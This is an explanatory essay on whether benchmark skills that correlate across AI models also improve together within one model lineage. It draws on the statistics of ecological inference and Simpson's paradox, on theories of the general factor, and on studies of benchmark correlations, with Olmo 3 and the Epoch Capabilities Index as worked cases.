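# Correlated skills across AI models and the growth of skills within one model lineage

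## The two claims and why they are confused

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks on a computer. Developers and outside testers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as competition math problems or programming exercises with automatic tests. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. This correlation is strong enough that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

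People often infer from the correlation between skills that making a model more capable will improve all of its skills at once, including those that could give an AI system power, such as breaking into computers, persuading people, and planning against opponents. That claim is about how a single model changes as its developer improves it. A comparison of many different models can give the same result whether the claim is true or false.

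### How developers build a model: the case of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. It is a good example because Ai2 published the training data, the code and copies of the models saved at intermediate stages of training, along with the finished models. The models come in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

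*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's training stages in order. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, program code and other text. The team then trained it on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and after that on long documents so that it could handle long inputs. These stages produced the base model, Olmo 3 Base. A base model is good at continuing a text, and post-training adapts it for a particular use, such as conversation.

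Post-training for Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, had three steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns to favour the better answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems, and the training rewards successful attempts, such as programs that pass their tests. Olmo 3 Instruct went through the same three steps with different data, chosen for short, direct replies and the use of software tools. A third version, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RL.

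A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one moment in its training. Ai2 released checkpoints from every major stage of Olmo 3's training, so anyone can run the same benchmark on the model before and after a stage such as reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes in language models, uses checkpoints of this kind to follow three base models step by step.

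A lineage is a series of models or checkpoints related either by descent or by release. The base model, the SFT checkpoint, the preference-tuned checkpoint and the finished Think model form a lineage by descent, since each starts from the parameters of the one before. OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 form a lineage of releases, which are successive models from one developer that may or may not inherit parameters from the last. Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 from scratch on a new body of text. But according to Ai2's public announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025), the team made Olmo 3.1 Think by resuming the reinforcement learning run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model for another 21 days, so it descends directly from the earlier release. The distinction matters for evidence because a researcher usually knows which training came between two neighbouring checkpoints, whereas the data, methods and size may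 all have changed together between two releases.

### The population claim and the lineage claim

The population claim is that, across many models from many developers, scores on different skills are positively correlated. It implies, for example, that if you pick two models at random from a public leaderboard, the one that is better at mathematics will usually be better at programming too.

The lineage claim is that raising the general capability of one model or model family raises all its skills together. It implies, for example, that if Ai2 makes the next Olmo more capable overall, that model will also be better at finding security holes, changing people's minds and planning a campaign. Taken literally, the claim is false if even one skill fails to improve. Few people would insist on every skill, though, and in practice the claim matters for hacking, persuasion and strategic planning rather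 than for skills such as rhyming.

The two claims are easy to confuse because the same sentence can express either. "More capable models are better hackers" can mean that higher-ranked models hack better than lower-ranked ones, or that a given model will hack better once its developer has improved it. A single index like the ECI adds to the confusion by placing rival companies' models and successive versions of one company's model on the same scale, so a gap between two competitors looks the same as an improvement by one of them.

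### Rising together without transfer

The lineage claim also has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form, co-movement, is that skills rise together over successive models in a lineage, whatever the cause. The stronger form is that raising general capability causes the rise.

A hypothetical developer has separate teams for mathematics, programming and office work, each with its own training data and budget. All three teams deliver improvements before every release, so each release beats the last in all three subjects. Co-movement is perfect, but transfer, meaning a change in one skill caused by training aimed at another, is zero. If the developer closed the office-work team, that skill would stop improving while the other two kept improving.

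Real developers work at least partly in this way. For the Think model, Ettinger and colleagues assembled post-training data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation, and they ran separate RL-Zero series for several of these domains. Commercial developers buy such material on a large scale. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, interviewed people who build or use reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the result. Demand began with mathematics and coding, then spread to office work such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records. A single task typically costs between $200 and $2,000, and one interviewee said a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000.

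With this spending, skills could rise together even with no transfer at all, so a joint rise is by itself weak evidence for the causal version. The spending does not rule out transfer, however. A company could buy tasks in fifty domains and find that each batch also helps a little with the other forty-nine. One researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that "leverage common skills", a preference that makes most sense if practice on one task can help with another.

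Psychologists have argued over a similar problem since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on diverse mental tests were positively correlated and proposed a general factor behind them. Today the term means a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates this statistical regularity from the idea of a real capacity that causes the scores to correlate. The regularity can exist without the capacity, just as a stock market index rises when most shares rise but does not cause them to rise.

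The ECI is likewise a summary of scores, so if "raising general capability" just meant "raising the ECI", the supposed cause would consist of its own effects. The causal version of the lineage claim is testable only if the phrase refers to something a developer can do, such as pretraining a larger model on more text, whose effects on separate skills a researcher can then measure. Krakauer also points out that, unlike in human testing, developers design each AI model to improve on its predecessors and optimize against benchmarks they already know. This could raise many scores at once without any single capacity behind them.

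Both versions of the lineage claim appear in developers' announcements. When Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered to selected organisations for defensive security work under the name Project Glasswing, it called the model's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result of that broader capability". This is the causal version. But the reason Anthropic gave was only that a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its vulnerabilities. That reason plausibly supports transfer from programming to a closely related skill, but it has no bearing on persuasion. In a post about widening the project, Anthropic forecast that capabilities "will continue to improve across all domains". This is the co-movement version, and it could come true with or without transfer.

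### The "deep" world and the "contingent" world

Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, found that a single dimension dominates benchmark scores. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* ("Claudiness" is a secondary pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models), Burnham usefully framed the disagreement by describing two possible worlds in which that would happen.

In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving each takes unrelated work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

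AI has at times resembled each world. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any human but could do nothing else, as expected in the contingent world. Early large language models looked more like the deep world. Developers trained them only to predict the next token in loosely filtered web text, and the models overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

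The score tables that developers publish with a new model do not distinguish the deep world from the contingent world. Burnham's example is Google's table for Gemini 3, which showed the model ahead on nineteen diverse benchmarks. Such a table would appear in the deep world because the one ability improved, and in the contingent world because Google worked on nineteen separate improvements, or on enough to cover the nineteen benchmarks. The invented scores below follow one developer through four releases. The developer works on both coding and hacking for the first three releases, and only on coding for the fourth.

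| Release | Trained skills | Deep world: coding | Deep world: hacking | Contingent world: coding | Contingent world: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | Both | 45 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| 3 | Both | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 4 | Coding only | 75 | 65 | 75 | 50 |

The two worlds produce identical scores through the third release, and more benchmarks or more releases of the same kind would not distinguish them. The fourth release distinguishes them because the developer did not train one of the skills. An ordinary table of scores does not show what the developer trained for, so a reader cannot tell a release like the fourth from the others.

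The two worlds are extremes, and the real one could be deep for some skills and contingent for others. For example, training on code might greatly improve hacking but do little for persuasion. Burnham still considered the question open in August 2026: Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) includes both why benchmark scores are all correlated and how well reinforcement learning carries over to tasks far from the training data.

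### What depends on the answer

If the causal version of the lineage claim is true, a developer trying only to improve a coding model should expect its hacking, persuasion and strategic planning to improve as well, even though nobody trained those skills. Leaving hacking exercises out of the training data would give little protection. But the developer would get some warning, since a jump in general capability would be a reason to expect a jump in the dangerous skills and to test for them before release.

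If the claim is false, a general index is a poor guide to any particular danger, so the developer has to measure hacking, persuasion and planning separately and forecast each from its own record. Holding back a single skill becomes realistic, because a skill that nobody trains will lag, though it may lag only until somebody decides to pay for it. In this contingent world, Burnham writes, every point of improvement on every benchmark "must be paid for". Burnham still expects capabilities to keep improving quite generally there, as long as developers have the money, data and computing power.

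Some skills are much harder to train directly than others. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a 2026 essay, describes the leading laboratories as betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will produce general problem-solving ability, and calls it an open empirical question whether this will work. The essay argues that present training methods need tasks a model can attempt thousands of times in parallel, each time from an identical starting point. Software and much of hacking meet this requirement, since a developer can copy a vulnerable program as often as it likes. An election campaign doesn't, because it takes months, involves real people, and can't be rerun with one decision changed. The essay raises the question of what environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. A developer can train hacking directly whether or not the laboratories'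 bet succeeds, but for that level of political skill it would depend almost entirely on transfer from other training.

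## Why differences between models do not reveal change within one

The population claim compares different models, while the lineage claim describes how one model changes as its developer improves it. Inferring the second from the first is an ecological inference, which draws a conclusion about individuals, or about change within them, from differences between groups or individuals. Such inferences have a long record of failure in sociology and psychology, for reasons that also apply to benchmark scores.

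### Birthplace and literacy in the 1930 census

In the first half of the twentieth century, researchers studying how two traits were related in people often had figures only for areas. They might know what share of each district was unemployed and what share voted for a party, but not how the unemployed voted. So they correlated the area percentages and drew conclusions about people. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, checked this practice against the 1930 United States census, which had figures for both areas and individuals.

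Among people aged ten and over, about 10% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with about 3% of the native-born. Across individuals, then, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive, though small, at 0.118. Across states it was −0.526, because states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Across nine large regions it was −0.619. Immigrants were less literate than natives, but they tended to settle in states where the natives were unusually literate. (In 2011 Manfred te Grotenhuis and colleagues found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data. Their corrected figure for states is −0.46, which still has the opposite sign to the figure for individuals.)

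In Robinson's other comparison, between race and illiteracy, the group-level correlations had the correct sign but were much larger than the individual one. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine regions.

Area percentages are misleading because they do not show how many people have both traits. In New England, the census counted 6.7 million people, of whom 76,000 were Black, 244,000 were illiterate, and 4,000 were both. With the same totals for each trait, the percentages would be the same whether none or all of the 76,000 Black people were illiterate.

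The same problem applies to model families and their versions as to states and their residents. Across several companies, the models' average scores on coding and persuasion can correlate perfectly, whether or not the versions that code better within one company's series also persuade better.

### Simpson's paradox

An association in a whole population can reverse within every subgroup, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with simplified figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley. Overall, 84% of men and 78% of women got in, but one faculty accepted 91% of men and 97% of women, and the other accepted 20% of men and 33% of women. Women did worse overall because 30% of them, but only 10% of the men, applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants.

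Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, show that the paradox occurs with continuous measurements, including most benchmark scores, as well as with yes-or-no outcomes such as admission. Holding another variable fixed can reverse, weaken or strengthen an association.

Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which 1.67% of randomly generated tables showed a complete reversal. That is fairly rare, but a correlation that merely vanishes within subgroups would also invalidate the inference from the population claim to the lineage claim. People are also bad at spotting the problem. In experiments that Kievit and colleagues describe, participants correctly identified which school was harder to enter, which sex applied there more often, and how well each sex did within each school, but still concluded from the overall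 totals that the university had discriminated against women.

### Splitting a correlation into two parts

A short formula separates what a leaderboard owes to differences between families from what it owes to differences within them. Let X be a model's coding score, Y its persuasion score, and F the family it belongs to. The covariance of X and Y is the average, over all models, of the product of the two scores' distances from their overall means. It is positive when models that are above average in one skill tend to be above average in the other. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. The law of total covariance states that

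Cov(X,Y) = Cov(E[X|F], E[Y|F]) + E[Cov(X,Y|F)]

E[X|F] is the average coding score of a model's family. The first term on the right is the covariance that would remain if every model scored at its family's average. It is positive when families that code well on average also persuade well on average. Cov(X,Y|F) is the covariance among the versions of a single family, measured from that family's averages. The second term is the mean of this covariance over families, weighted by their number of models. It is positive when versions that code better than others in their family also tend to persuade better.

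The formula is exact. For each skill, a model's distance from the overall average equals its family average's distance from the overall average plus the model's distance from its family average. Multiplying these sums for the two skills gives four products. The two that combine a family's distance with a model's distance average to zero, because the models' distances from their family average sum to zero within each family.

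The population claim is about the left-hand side of the formula, while the co-movement version of the lineage claim is about what happens within each family, which appears only in the second term. In the invented example below, three families have three versions each. From one version to the next, coding rises by 5 points and persuasion falls by 2.

| Family | Version 1 (coding, persuasion) | Version 2 | Version 3 | Correlation within the family |
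|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25, 32 | 30, 30 | 35, 28 | −1 |
| B | 45, 52 | 50, 50 | 55, 48 | −1 |
| C | 65, 72 | 70, 70 | 75, 68 | −1 |

Within each family, persuasion falls as coding improves, yet across all nine models the two skills have a correlation of about 0.94. Their total covariance is 260, the sum of a between-family term of 266.7 and a within-family term of −6.7. Dividing 260 by the product of the standard deviations, 16.8 for coding and 16.4 for persuasion, gives 0.94.

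Now suppose that persuasion rises by 2 points with each version instead of falling. The correlation within each family changes from −1 to 1, but the correlation across the nine models changes only from 0.94 to 0.99. With so few models and noisy benchmarks, nobody could reliably tell 0.94 from 0.99.

The overall correlation in the example is high despite the trade-off within each family because the versions of a family differ much less than the families do. If the movements within each family were four times as large, with the same trade-off, the overall correlation would fall to 0.39. A very high correlation on a leaderboard where each family spans a wide range of scores is therefore evidence against a steep trade-off within most families, but it is not evidence of transfer. Since the second term is an average, one family can trade off while the others rise.

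### Comparing people and following one person

Good typists are faster and more accurate than poor ones, so across people, faster typing goes with fewer errors. But when any one typist speeds up, they make more errors. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) use this example in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* and credit it to the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. The two correlations differ because practice makes some typists faster and more accurate than others, while hurrying makes any one typist faster but less accurate.

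The psychologist Peter Molenaar made the general argument in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), where "idiographic" means concerned with the single individual. His argument rests on whether a process is ergodic, meaning that the statistics of many individuals at one moment match those of one individual followed over a long time. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) sets out two conditions for ergodicity. The process must be stationary, which implies, for example, that scores have no trend. It must also be homogeneous, so that the same rules generate every individual's behaviour. People seldom meet this second condition, though particles in a gas roughly do. Model lineages violate stationarity by design, because developers make new versions to beat the old ones.

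The number of dimensions can also differ between a population and its members. Kievit and colleagues report simulations of populations in which each person varied over time along two, three or four separate dimensions. A statistical model with a single factor still adequately fitted a snapshot of the whole population. So skills within a lineage could change along several independent dimensions even though Krakauer and Burnham found one dominant factor across AI models.

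A general factor is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that a statistical model infers from test results. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in 2003 that standard models of this type support a causal reading only for differences between people. A difference in general intelligence may be the reason one person scores higher than another, but it doesn't follow that general intelligence causes anything within either person. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, discusses an objection from Weinberger, who held that a latent variable must be a cause within a subject if it is a cause at all. Neither view supports inferring the lineage claim just from a factor found by comparing models. On the 2003 view, such a factor has no implications for a single model. On Weinberger's view, it has such implications only if it is a cause, which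 a good statistical fit across models can't establish.

Fisher and colleagues compared the two kinds of correlation in six existing data sets with many measurements of each person, mostly diaries in which people rated their moods. They correlated pairs of variables over time within each person and across people at one moment. On average, the two methods agreed in four of nine comparisons and disagreed in five. Depressed mood and anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, correlated at 0.75 across people but only 0.47 within a person. For fear and avoidance, the figures were 0.46 and 0.23. The average correlation kept its sign in all nine comparisons, so in these data, correlating across people inflated the links between variables much more than it reversed them.

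Individuals differed from the group more than these averages suggest. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* calls the fear and avoidance result striking because a small portion of people had a negative correlation, and seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it. Fisher and colleagues emphasise that correlations varied 2.09 to 4 times as much between people as between cross-sections. That comparison is somewhat uneven, because every cross-section pools dozens of people, largely the same ones each time, so the cross-sections were bound to resemble each other. The spread between people is still informative on its own. The within-person correlations between depressed mood and anhedonia had a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.23, which puts some people near zero and others near 0.9.

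McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) found that some published claims in experimental psychology, based on typical group-level analyses, described only a small minority of the participants. They also showed with simulated data that a set of effects can appear in a group even when no participant shows all of them. Similarly, a finding about the average model family may not describe any actual developer's series of models.

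### Three mechanisms that produce the same correlations

Even perfectly measured correlations between skills do not show why the skills correlate. Suppose that across many models, every pair of skills among coding, hacking and persuasion has a correlation of 0.5. At least three mechanisms could produce that result.

Spearman explained the correlations by a common cause. In a simple version, each skill's score is the sum of a general ability shared by all three skills and a part specific to that skill. If the two parts vary equally and independently across models, every pair of skills correlates at 0.5.

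Godfrey Thomson offered an alternative, his sampling theory, in 1916. As Krakauer recounts in reviewing this debate, Thomson accepted the statistical factor but denied that a single capacity lies behind it. He proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small processes, and that two tests correlate to the extent that their samples overlap. Suppose coding requires tracing how a program runs and working out what a person wants, hacking requires tracing how a program runs and anticipating an opponent, and persuasion requires working out what a person wants and anticipating an opponent. If these three processes vary equally and independently, every pair of skills shares one process out of two and correlates at 0.5, even though no process contributes to all three skills.

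In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, in which skills that start out independent help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary reads more easily, and reading enlarges that vocabulary. In a simplified version with three skills, each skill starts at its own independent strength and settles at that strength plus one-fifth of the final level of each of the other two. Every pair of skills then again correlates at exactly 0.5.

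The three correlation matrices are identical, so the matrix alone cannot identify the mechanism. Training a single skill can help identify it, because the effect on the other skills depends on the mechanism. The table shows the result for each of these simple versions when training raises coding by 10 points.

| Mechanism | What the coding training changes | Hacking | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
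| Common cause | The general ability | +10 | +10 |
| Common cause | Only the part specific to coding | 0 | 0 |
| Overlapping processes | Both of coding's processes, equally | +5 | +5 |
| Overlapping processes | Only tracing how a program runs | +10 | 0 |
| Mutualism | Coding's own strength | +2.5, after a delay | +2.5, after a delay |

The first row is Burnham's "deep" world. In the second, even a real general ability would not guarantee transfer, since a developer might improve a model's coding with material that helps with nothing else. If processes overlap, side effects depend on which processes the training improves, so a rise in hacking skill would be no reason to expect a rise in persuasion skill. Under mutualism, transfer takes time, so a test run immediately after the coding training could miss most of it. Mutualism could also work through the developer, who can use a model that codes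 better to help build training tasks for its successor's other skills.

These mechanisms can also operate together, and the sizes in the table follow from the invented starting numbers. For a real model, the correlation of 0.5 would be consistent with a gain in persuasion anywhere from 0 to 10 points.

### A reversal that vanishes: confidence and reasoning in eight languages

Researchers have already run into this problem in data from language models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how much the answer depends on it. They gave four openly available models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. In one test, they replaced a single word in a model's written reasoning with its opposite and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. A large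 fall means the model was relying on the reasoning.

On questions that mainly require knowledge, the models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident. Across the eight language averages, the correlation between confidence and reliance was −0.97. Within each language, however, the models relied on their reasoning no more for less confident answers than for confident ones, and the average correlation was −0.01. The pattern across languages therefore does not show that a model leans on its reasoning whenever it is unsure of an answer.

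Resck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 216 combinations of measures, tests and question types. The absolute correlation averaged 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them. They suggest that the models were trained on much less text in some languages, and so can recall fewer answers in those languages. The one-word change noticeably lowered the probability of the original answer for 4% of knowledge questions in English and 35% in Yoruba. A cause that affects a whole language makes the languages differ without creating any link between individual answers.

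Some of the contrast could come from noise, which mostly averages out over many questions but weakens correlations between single answers. Noise is unlikely to explain all of it, because the slope also went from −10.0 between languages to about zero within them. However, the −0.97 correlation comes from only eight languages, and languages are not model families. The result shows that the error is easy to make with data from language models, but it is not direct evidence of whether coding and persuasion rise together.

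### When the inference holds

The population claim therefore does not support the lineage claim, but the lineage claim could still be true. Kievit and colleagues give an example where a similar inference reached a true conclusion. People with higher testosterone tend to be more aggressive, which is compatible with an injection of testosterone making a person more aggressive, less aggressive or neither. The experiments they cite found that extra testosterone does increase aggression, and that provoking aggression raises testosterone.

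Comparisons between individuals can also narrow the possible theories. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that the evidence that smoking causes cancer came largely from comparing people with one another. Such comparisons can't show by themselves what happens within an individual, but a theory that makes predictions at both levels has to fit them. Anyone who thinks that every gain in coding takes away much of a model's mathematical ability has to explain why the models at the top of the leaderboards are good at both.

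Full ergodicity would guarantee agreement between the two levels, but the lineage claim requires less. Correlations between models will be a good guide to change within a lineage if whatever makes the families differ also drives the change from one version to the next, and if it affects the skills in the same proportions in every lineage. Nothing else that changes between versions may move the skills in different directions, and the benchmarks must measure the same thing in early and late versions. Suppose the three invented families differ only in pretraining compute, and each increase raises coding and persuasion equally. If the versions within each family also differ only in pretraining compute, their scores will rise along the same line that connects the family averages.

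Robinson doubted that the two kinds of correlation would ever match in census data. They can be equal under Robinson's formula only if the average correlation within areas is at least as high as the correlation across all individuals, and people in the same area tend to be too alike for that. Model lineages may be an exception, because a series that runs from a weak early model to a strong recent one can cover almost as wide a range of scores as the whole leaderboard, so the correlation within it can be just as high.

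Differences between individuals might also match change within an individual more closely for AI models than for people, because most large language models use the same type of neural network, the transformer, and first learn by predicting the next token. Krakauer suggests that if this shared architecture and training objective produce the correlation between benchmarks, the general factor is closer to a real mechanism than to a statistical summary. Such a mechanism would also make the lineages more homogeneous, so an effect of further pretraining in one would be more likely to appear in the others. However, shared training data could produce the same correlation without any such mechanism.

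Shared architecture does not guarantee that skills which correlate across models will improve together within one. People have similar brain structures, yet faster typists tend to be more accurate, while each person makes more errors when typing faster. The inference depends on whether the same cause is at work in both comparisons. Greater size and more pretraining account for many of the differences between model families, and a developer that pretrains a larger base model on more text changes its own lineage in the same way. If the developer instead trains an existing model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, correlations across models are a much weaker guide to how that model's skill at persuasion will change.

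## Studies that compare many models at once

Evidence that skills are correlated across AI models comes from tables of benchmark scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Since 2023, researchers have analysed such tables with methods that psychologists developed for human test scores. They broadly confirm the correlation, but they report anywhere from one to eight underlying dimensions. Much of that disagreement comes from differences in how they counted dimensions.

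### From a table of scores to a single dimension

A study might test a hundred models on coding, hacking and persuasion. Subtracting each test's average from its scores, then dividing by the test's standard deviation, puts all three tests on the same scale. Each test's scores then have an average of 0 and a variance, which measures how widely they are spread, of 1.

Researchers then calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks and arrange the results in a square grid called the correlation matrix. Some first replace the scores with ranks, so that the correlation depends only on how similarly two benchmarks rank the models.

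Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. If every pair of the three tests correlates at 0.5, the first component weights them equally and has a variance of 2. The tests have a total variance of 3, so the first component explains about 67% of it. The other two components, uncorrelated with the first and with each other, explain about 17% each.

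"Variance explained" is the share of the spread among models that a single number per model can reproduce. A value of 67% does not mean that 67% of a model's coding skill is general ability. It also does not identify a cause, because a common cause, overlapping processes and mutualism can all produce the correlations of 0.5 that give this value.

The percentage of variance explained by the first component also gives little information beyond the average correlation. With p benchmarks and an average correlation of r, the first component explains at least r + (1 − r)/p of the variance, and exactly that much if all the correlations are equal. With many benchmarks, this minimum is close to r.

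Factor analysis starts from the same matrix but, unlike PCA, separates the variance a benchmark shares with the others from the variance unique to it, which includes measurement noise. In the example, each test has a loading of 0.71 on a single factor, which is its correlation with that factor. The square of the loading, 0.5, is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. The factor therefore explains 50% of the total variance but 100% of the shared variance. The same matrix can yield 67%, 50% or 100%, depending on what is measured, so figures from different studies are comparable only if they measure the same thing.

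The analyst must also decide how many dimensions to keep. Parallel analysis keeps only the dimensions with more variance than the corresponding dimensions in random tables of the same shape. Kaiser's rule keeps every dimension with a variance above 1, the amount that a single benchmark contributes, and often keeps more dimensions than parallel analysis does.

### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

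In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public suite of tests. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, respectively. They concluded that language model capabilities are not monolithic.

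The three-factor model fitted poorly, as expected with so few AI models. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above, a single principal component would have explained at least 58% of the variance in these data. The three factors look more equal because the analysis rotated them, which redistributes variance so that each task loads mainly on one factor. So these data also contain a dominant dimension, along with some finer structure.

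Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and at −0.50 with the language modelling factor. Burnell and colleagues took this to indicate that a change that improves one ability might impair another. This inference uses differences between models to predict changes within one model. Their sample would allow a more direct comparison between GPT-3 models and their instruction-tuned InstructGPT counterparts, but the correlations pool these with models from many other developers.

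Later the same year, Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analyzed all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. One factor explained 85% of the variance in scores on 22 tests, and also 85% in a smaller dataset of 88 models and ten language tests. But most of the 22 tests were subject exams from a single multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, so they shared a format as well as whatever ability they measured. Ilić also did not remove near-copies, although many of the models were slightly modified versions of the same few originals.

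Ilić and Gignac addressed the second problem in a 2024 follow-up, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models and removed those with very similar scores or names, which left 591. Across 12 tests, the general factor explained about 66% of the variance, down from 85%. Removing the near-copies probably did not cause the drop, because less strictly filtered samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results. The drop more likely came from a different mix of tests, with more mathematics, and a different statistical model. Nine of the 12 tests still came from MMLU.

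Even 66% is higher than the 40 to 50% that Ilić and Gignac cite as typical for the general factor in people. They attribute part of the difference to the length of the benchmarks, since a test with hundreds of questions has little random error to weaken its correlations. But the average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still above the 0.45 to 0.50 usual for people, so length doesn't explain the whole difference.

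Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence". One reason was that none of the tests measured spatial ability. Another was Gignac's earlier argument that language models may show achievement rather than intelligence, because intelligence involves solving novel problems and a model may have learned the relevant material in training. The 2024 paper leaves open whether the factor reflects achievement or intelligence. The distinction matters for the lineage claim because models could do well on all 12 tests if their training covered many subjects, and a skill left out of that training might not improve with the others.

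### Larger and newer tables

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 reasoning tasks, such as tracking shuffled objects and spotting sarcasm. Correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Parallel analysis suggested keeping five factors, but the largest accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns interprets this factor mainly as a proxy for model size.

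Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard whose operator had tested every model in the same way. The data included 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, which covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, instruction following and simulated professional work. (A configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort, so one model can appear several times.) Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance (9.53 out of 12). The second had a variance of 0.91, below the 1.57 that parallel analysis required, so Zhu kept only the first.

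The studies are easier to compare if the formula above puts them on the same basis:

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Minimum share of the first component | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 58% | 3 |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 0.84 | 85% | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 75% | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 66% | 5 |
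| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 81% | 1 |

Zhu's 81% is slightly above the 79.4% reported for the scores themselves because the average correlation of 0.79 is for ranks. The studies keep between one and five dimensions, but in every table a single component would explain more than half of the variance. Krakauer found a larger share, 90%, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks.

A dominant factor can exist alongside large gaps in what a model can do, because correlations depend on how models compare with one another. If every model lost 20 points on one benchmark, the correlations would stay the same. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor across 156 models and then gave ten models tests adapted from neuropsychology. On one test, which involves searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of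 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.99 when it also received a text description.

### Epoch AI's correlations and its index

Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated the rank correlation between each pair of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on another almost as well when the two are in different categories as when they are in the same one.

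The analysis covers 15 benchmarks, and some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. If two benchmarks rank five models identically, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.9, and swapping a separate pair of neighbours lowers it to 0.8. The medians are steadier than any single pair's correlation, but the gap between 0.68 and 0.79 is not precise.

Epoch AI also warns that a wide range of release dates inflates the correlations. Its scores for METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, which are closer in ability, so another benchmark could more easily rank them differently.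 Benchmarks will probably agree less about this year's models than the medians suggest.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. Each model gets one capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If its capability is half a unit higher and the slope is 2, it should score 73%. A computer program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions come as close as possible to the real scores.

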